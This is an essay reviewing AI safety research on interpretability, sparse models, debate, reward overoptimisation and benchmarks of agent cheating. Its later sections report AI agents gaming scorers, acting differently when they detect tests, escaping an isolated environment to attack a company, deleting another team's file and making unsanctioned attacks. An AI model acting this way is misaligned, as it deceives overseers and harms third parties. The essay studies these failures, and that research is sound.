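Dan Hendrycks, who also worked on *Utility Engineering*, and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that people should not expect to find a compact mechanism in a large network. They criticize mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network from its individual units and connections. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up about a kilobyte, a billion times less. If such a short explanation were adequate, they write, developers could probably have built a far smaller model. A summary would also leave out the rare cases that simple rules don't cover, which are often the dangerous ones.

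Hendrycks and Hiscott also list disappointing results. Some methods for highlighting the parts of a picture that matter to a network gave much the same result after researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. A unit in one language model seemed to respond to a clear pattern until researchers tried a different collection of text. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down, as meteorologists study weather without tracking molecules. Looking for utilities in a model's answers is consistent with this approach, since it doesn't require explaining the mechanism that produces them.

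The argument from size is weaker than it sounds, because much of a language model's size may hold facts. A telephone directory is long, but the rule for finding a name in it is short. An explanation of how a model chooses its actions could likewise be much shorter than a full account of the facts it stores. The point about rare cases is harder to answer, because an explanation that covers 99% of a model's decisions may still miss an important one.

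Some interpretability researchers have reached similar conclusions from experience. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. His team has given up complete reverse-engineering as its main aim and now works on problems directly relevant to safety, using specific tasks to measure its progress.

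The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal numbers as a longer list with only a few active entries, in the hope that each entry will stand for one concept. The team's account of the change, *a pragmatic vision for interpretability*, says that it had expected classifiers built on these entries to handle unfamiliar data better, but that they mostly did not. Nanda said in the 80,000 Hours interview that he had instead become "a big convert to probes" because they are simple and boring, and they work.

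The team's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers identified a direction in its internal numbers that corresponded to this recognition and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) stressed that this simple method had worked better than more complex ones.

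This experiment did more than show that concepts can be read from the network, since changing the internal numbers changed the behaviour. It required no theory of the model as an agent. The result is still not conclusive, because such a change can push a network into a state it would never reach by itself, as McGrath and colleagues caution.

A commenter on the team's post objected to the change of aim, arguing that nobody could have predicted the practical benefits of Newton's or Darwin's theories, and that demanding such predictions steers researchers away from deep science. Another replied that nearly all progress comes from small steps. The team does not rule out that complete reverse-engineering could succeed with more time and investment.

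### The cost of building interpretability in

If ordinary training produces tangled networks, developers could change the training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero, gradually keeping fewer. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each unit then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept across many units.

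They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right bracket or quotation mark. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do the task with every other part frozen at its average value. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall accuracy.

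One circuit decides whether to end a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark:

1. One unit becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. When the text is about to end, an attention head (a component that copies information between positions) uses the first unit to locate the opening mark.
3. It copies the second unit's value to the current position, and the model outputs the matching mark.

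The entire circuit has 12 parts and nine connections. Deleting the small circuits ruined performance on their tasks, but freezing the rest of the network did not. So for these tasks, the concepts are readable and the network uses them.

Understanding a second circuit also let the researchers predict a mistake. The circuit estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. They expected the average to become too small in a very long list, causing the model to close only one list when it should close two. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability, whose circuits nobody had worked out.

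*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

The circuits behind a model's high-level goals and principles must be far larger than those that handle quotation marks. In a comment on the forum post *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by leogao (2025), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could scale to them. Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day on each circuit they interpreted by hand, and they have not scaled beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the models interpretable. They also acknowledge that capable models may do complex things in ways that no simple description can capture, as Hendrycks and Hiscott believe.

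Gao and colleagues also estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a dense model of equal ability. If the dense model cost $100 million to train, the sparse one would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. The gap exists partly because current chips suit dense networks better. It is not the usual failure of hand-built knowledge, since sparsity is a general preference and contains no knowledge of Python. The researchers see room for improvement but doubt that sparse networks of this kind will ever be as efficient as dense ones.

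The table gives a rough estimate, based on Epoch AI's growth rates, of how long a developer would have to wait for additional compute to make up for such an overhead if it stayed the same at every scale.

| Extra compute needed | Delay if compute grows fivefold a year | Delay if only chips improve, by 49% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 months | 21 months |
| 10 times | 17 months | 6 years |
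| 100 times | 2.9 years | 12 years |
| 1,000 times | 4.3 years | 17 years |

Even if the method worked at that size, a sparse model trained on today's largest budget would, at the current overhead, only match dense models from about three or four years ago. Gao and colleagues propose a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, which researchers could study for patterns that also occur in dense models.

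An option that takes less compute is to explain only part of a dense model. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal numbers. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. A second test had a weaker effect. They suggest using the method for narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, where a developer could spare the extra compute.

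To compete as a main product without government help, an interpretable design would probably need an overhead closer to twofold than tenfold. At the faster growth rate, a twofold overhead means a delay of about five months, compared with 17 for a tenfold one. The overhead would also have to stay constant or shrink as models grew. One encouraging sign is that larger sparse models with the same number of non-zero weights were both more capable and easier to interpret. But the largest of these models are still tiny, and nobody has yet used one to find a goal.

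## Does the lesson apply to safety methods?

Sparse training makes a network easier to read, but it currently multiplies the compute a developer needs. Jesse Hoogland's *The Sweet Lesson* (2025) recommends looking for safety methods that turn more compute into more safety. If AI systems become more capable mainly through more compute, a safety method that never improves will fall behind them.

One commenter asked how this differed from scalable oversight, a field that studies how people can supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Another replied that methods in that field often improve with compute, but that researchers have tacitly hoped for this rather than required it.

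### Three methods that use more compute

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024, trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. The model first answers prompts with the relevant rules in its prompt. A second model, which is also given the rules, filters out the poor answers. OpenAI then trains the first model on the remaining answers and reasoning, but without the rules in the prompt, so that it learns to recall them. Nobody has to write example answers, and a model that reasons for longer has more chances to identify a rule that applies.

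In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, used the method to discourage covert rule-breaking. OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13% of tests before this training and 0.4% afterwards. But the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, and the researchers found that recognising a test made the models behave better.

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides who won. Suppose the question is whether White can force a win from some chess position within ten moves, counting each player's turn as a move. Checking every continuation would mean checking about 35^10, or nearly three quadrillion. In a debate, one system plays White, the other plays Black, and the judge follows only the ten moves they make. If both play perfectly, the result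 answers the question.

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly, compared with 60% without help, and more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues found that a weaker model successfully oversaw one 400 Elo points stronger only 52% of the time in their debate game, and they expected worse results with stronger systems. A dishonest debater may give an argument so long that nobody can find the mistake in it. Irving and others have since designed a version of debate that provably avoids this problem under certain assumptions.

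Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI would have no goals of its own. It would generate theories that might explain the evidence, weigh them by their probability, and estimate the chance that another AI's proposed action would do serious harm. If one theory has a probability of 70% and implies a 0.1% risk, and another has a probability of 30% and implies a 20% risk, the overall risk is about 6%. A guardrail with a limit of 1% would block the action. With more compute, the system could consider more theories and would be less likely to miss one like the second. Bengio and colleagues say its estimates converge on the correct prediction as compute grows, and in 2025 Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it. Hoogland asks whether this convergence can be proved for the proposed procedure, and how quickly the estimates improve. The speed matters more in practice, because AIXI is also ideal in the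 limit but is impossible to run.

A method can improve steadily with compute and still approach something unsafe. Hoogland therefore wants theorists to work out what each method converges to, and experimenters to check whether the theory's conditions hold. Theory is used here to analyze learning, and the bitter lesson is weakest as an argument against that use.

### Training on examples of good behaviour

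In *A "Bitter Lesson" Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* (2024), Roger Dearnaley applied Sutton's argument to training data. Language models learn to imitate the people who wrote their training text, and people sometimes lie and seek power. Dearnaley proposed generating a huge amount of synthetic text in which AI systems behave as people would want, and training on it from the start instead of correcting the model afterwards.

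Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues tested a similar idea in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) with models of 6.9 billion parameters. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%, while adding documents about misbehaving AI made them more misaligned. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

The proposal fits Sutton's lesson in that a model can write the examples, so their number grows with compute. But people still have to define good behaviour, and the model has to apply that definition correctly. If the model misapplies it, it can repeat the mistake in many documents. The tests also used small models, which have few opportunities to act on whatever values they have learned.

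### Written rules and learned values

Developers can write a rule, such as "never reveal a private address", or let a model learn from people's judgements. In the second approach, people compare pairs of answers and the developers train a reward model, a network that predicts which answer people will prefer. It gives each answer a score *r*, and usually treats the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B as

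1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

If A leads by one point, people should choose it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. Reinforcement learning then trains the main model to produce answers with high scores. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues used about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, without anyone having to define one. This resembles the change from grammar rules to statistics in machine translation.

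Companies still write rules as well. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update removed guidance meant for models that could not reason before answering. On October 29, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company also retired much of its detailed style guidance. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover.

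This looks like Sutton's lesson, since detailed rules helped weaker models and stronger ones can do without some of them. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds that the new version is similar in practice to the old one. The strictest prohibitions have not changed, and the order of priority among instructions is essentially the same. He thinks the document still consists of rules of action, whereas Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models emphasises character. He also objects that some of the retired guidance had little to do with style, such as a section telling the model to love humanity.

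OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully follow the new Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) reports, citing Reuters. Checking whether a model follows the Spec also takes some human work. OpenAI uses a second model to grade the answers, and in theory this grader needs only the Spec. But OpenAI wrote on its alignment blog that grading is more accurate if each test comes with a short rubric, which a person has to write or check.

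Sutton's ideal agent starts with a reward, which someone has to choose. The five values play that role, as the rules of Go did for AlphaZero, so they are not the kind of hand-built knowledge he criticises. Detailed instructions about how to serve the values are more like strategy, and OpenAI has started to cut some of them. On this view, the update follows Sutton's advice about methods and leaves the choice of goal to people. But the comparison with Go fails on scoring, because a simple program can apply the rules of Go and determine who won, while no program can calculate exactly how well an answer meets a standard such as "act with care".

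### Optimising an imperfect score

Developers who cannot measure what they want have to use a proxy, something measurable that usually goes along with it, such as a reward model's score. A chess program does not need a proxy because it optimises the result of the game itself. More optimisation reliably raises a proxy but may not improve what people wanted. This is Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

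Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimised a language model against the smaller models. The true reward rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

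Under reinforcement learning, the true reward closely followed

*R* = *d* (*a* − *b* ln *d*)

where *d* measures how far training has moved the language model's answers from its original ones. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities.) The constant *a* describes the early gains and *b* how quickly they disappear. The slope of this curve is *a* − *b* − *b* ln *d*, which is zero at

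*d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1)

Optimising beyond this point makes the answers worse. At e (about 2.7) times the best distance, the true reward has fallen back to its starting value, and after that the model is worse than it was before optimisation.

As reward models grew from three million to three billion parameters, *b* fell smoothly while *a* stayed almost constant, so the peak came later and was higher. The table shows this effect with invented numbers, using *a* = 1 in both columns.

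| Distance *d* | True reward, smaller reward model (*b* = 0.4) | True reward, larger reward model (*b* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| 20 | −4.0 | 2.0 |
| 30 | −10.8 | −0.6 |

The peaks are at distances of about 4.5 and 10.3. Using more compute for the reward model therefore makes the system safer, in line with the Sweet Lesson, but using more to optimise against a fixed reward model eventually does harm. A commenter on Hoogland's post cited the benefit of larger reward models as support for the proposal, but the same results show that a developer has to increase both kinds of compute together or stop optimising before the harm begins.

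Gao and colleagues link *b* mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may reward length without limit, and the language model will learn to ramble. More data reduced the problem, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Penalising the language model for moving too far from its original answers worked no better than stopping training early.

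Fresh judgements should help more. They calculate that training a new reward model at *k* equally spaced points adds *b* × *d* × ln *k* to the final true reward, provided *a* and *b* stay the same each time. With the values in the smaller model's column, four rounds would raise the reward at a distance of 10 from 0.8 to about 6.3. But every round needs new labels, and if people provide them, the supply does not grow with compute.

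They also compared language models of 1.2 billion and six billion parameters, and were surprised that the larger one did not overoptimise more: its true reward peaked at almost the same distance. This is mildly reassuring about scale, but they tested only two sizes, and they warn that the pattern might not hold once models are capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately. Their experiment also leaves out the difference between what human judges prefer and what people want. That difference appeared in Christiano's earlier work, where a robot hand learned to make the judges think it was grasping a ball.

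Later research found overoptimisation in methods that train directly on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the true reward and found that the same formula fitted well. But a simple quadratic curve in *d* fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula. Smaller models relied more on crude features such as length, and correcting for length did not stop the overoptimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues never found an explicit law for the amount of preference data, which developers would need to judge how many more human comparisons a larger training run requires.

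### Go programs with blind spots

Go can test whether capability brings robustness, because the true score is known. In 2022 and 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a superhuman open-source Go program built on AlphaZero's method. Their program won nearly all its games against KataGo but lost to ordinary amateurs. In its best-known strategy, it let KataGo surround some of its stones in a ring, then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not react to the danger until it was too late to save the ring. A strong amateur learned to beat KataGo the same way, without a computer's help during play. More search made KataGo harder to beat but did not remove the weakness.

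KataGo's developers then added examples of the trick to its training. Researchers also tried repeated rounds in which one program searched for weaknesses and the other learned to defend against them. In another test, they replaced the convolutional network with a Vision Transformer. These measures stopped some of the known attacks, but newly trained attackers still beat every new version. The Vision Transformer's failure suggests that the assumptions built into convolution were not the main cause of the vulnerability.

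Self-play had taught KataGo to beat opponents like itself, which do not play such odd moves. Its average strength was therefore a poor guide to its worst-case performance. Nobody has shown that more compute could never fix this, and the defences did make attacks harder. But Go has exact rules and allows unlimited practice games, advantages that developers of general AI systems lack.

### Cheating rates

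Agents that cheat on tasks show the proxy problem in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

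Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It averages results over 25 scenarios for each of 20 models. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to reach a goal. In one case, an agent asked to free some disk space deleted a large file that another team was using.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
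|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four models with public weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences are too large to be chance, at least between the top and the bottom of the table. The order of the best models is less certain because the ranges of uncertainty are wide. The range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private ones to developers.

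The results show that heavy training does not have to produce an agent that cheats often. It is still unclear whether scale helps or hurts, because the models also differ in data, training methods and safety work. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% to 4.1% between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, but an outsider cannot separate the effect of compute from that of a change in training. To isolate the effect of scale, a developer would have to train models of several sizes in the same way and test them on scenarios not used in training.

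Other tests can show a newer model behaving worse than its predecessors. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that GPT-6 Astra attacked forbidden targets more often than two earlier OpenAI models. However, the institute tested an older version of GPT-6 Astra than the one at the top of Gray Swan's table, and it had switched off the filters meant to block such attacks.

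An agent's surroundings can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. On a new problem, 70% of those agents cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work. A low cheating rate for one agent working alone is therefore a poor guide to how a large team will behave.

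Detection is also imperfect. In a separate study of cheating in cybersecurity tests, AISI used a language model to review each agent's actions and treated the results as lower bounds because the reviewer could miss cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more harm, even if they cheat no more often. Wider use also means more incidents. At a rate of 0.8%, agents carrying out a million such tasks a day would cheat about 8,000 times.
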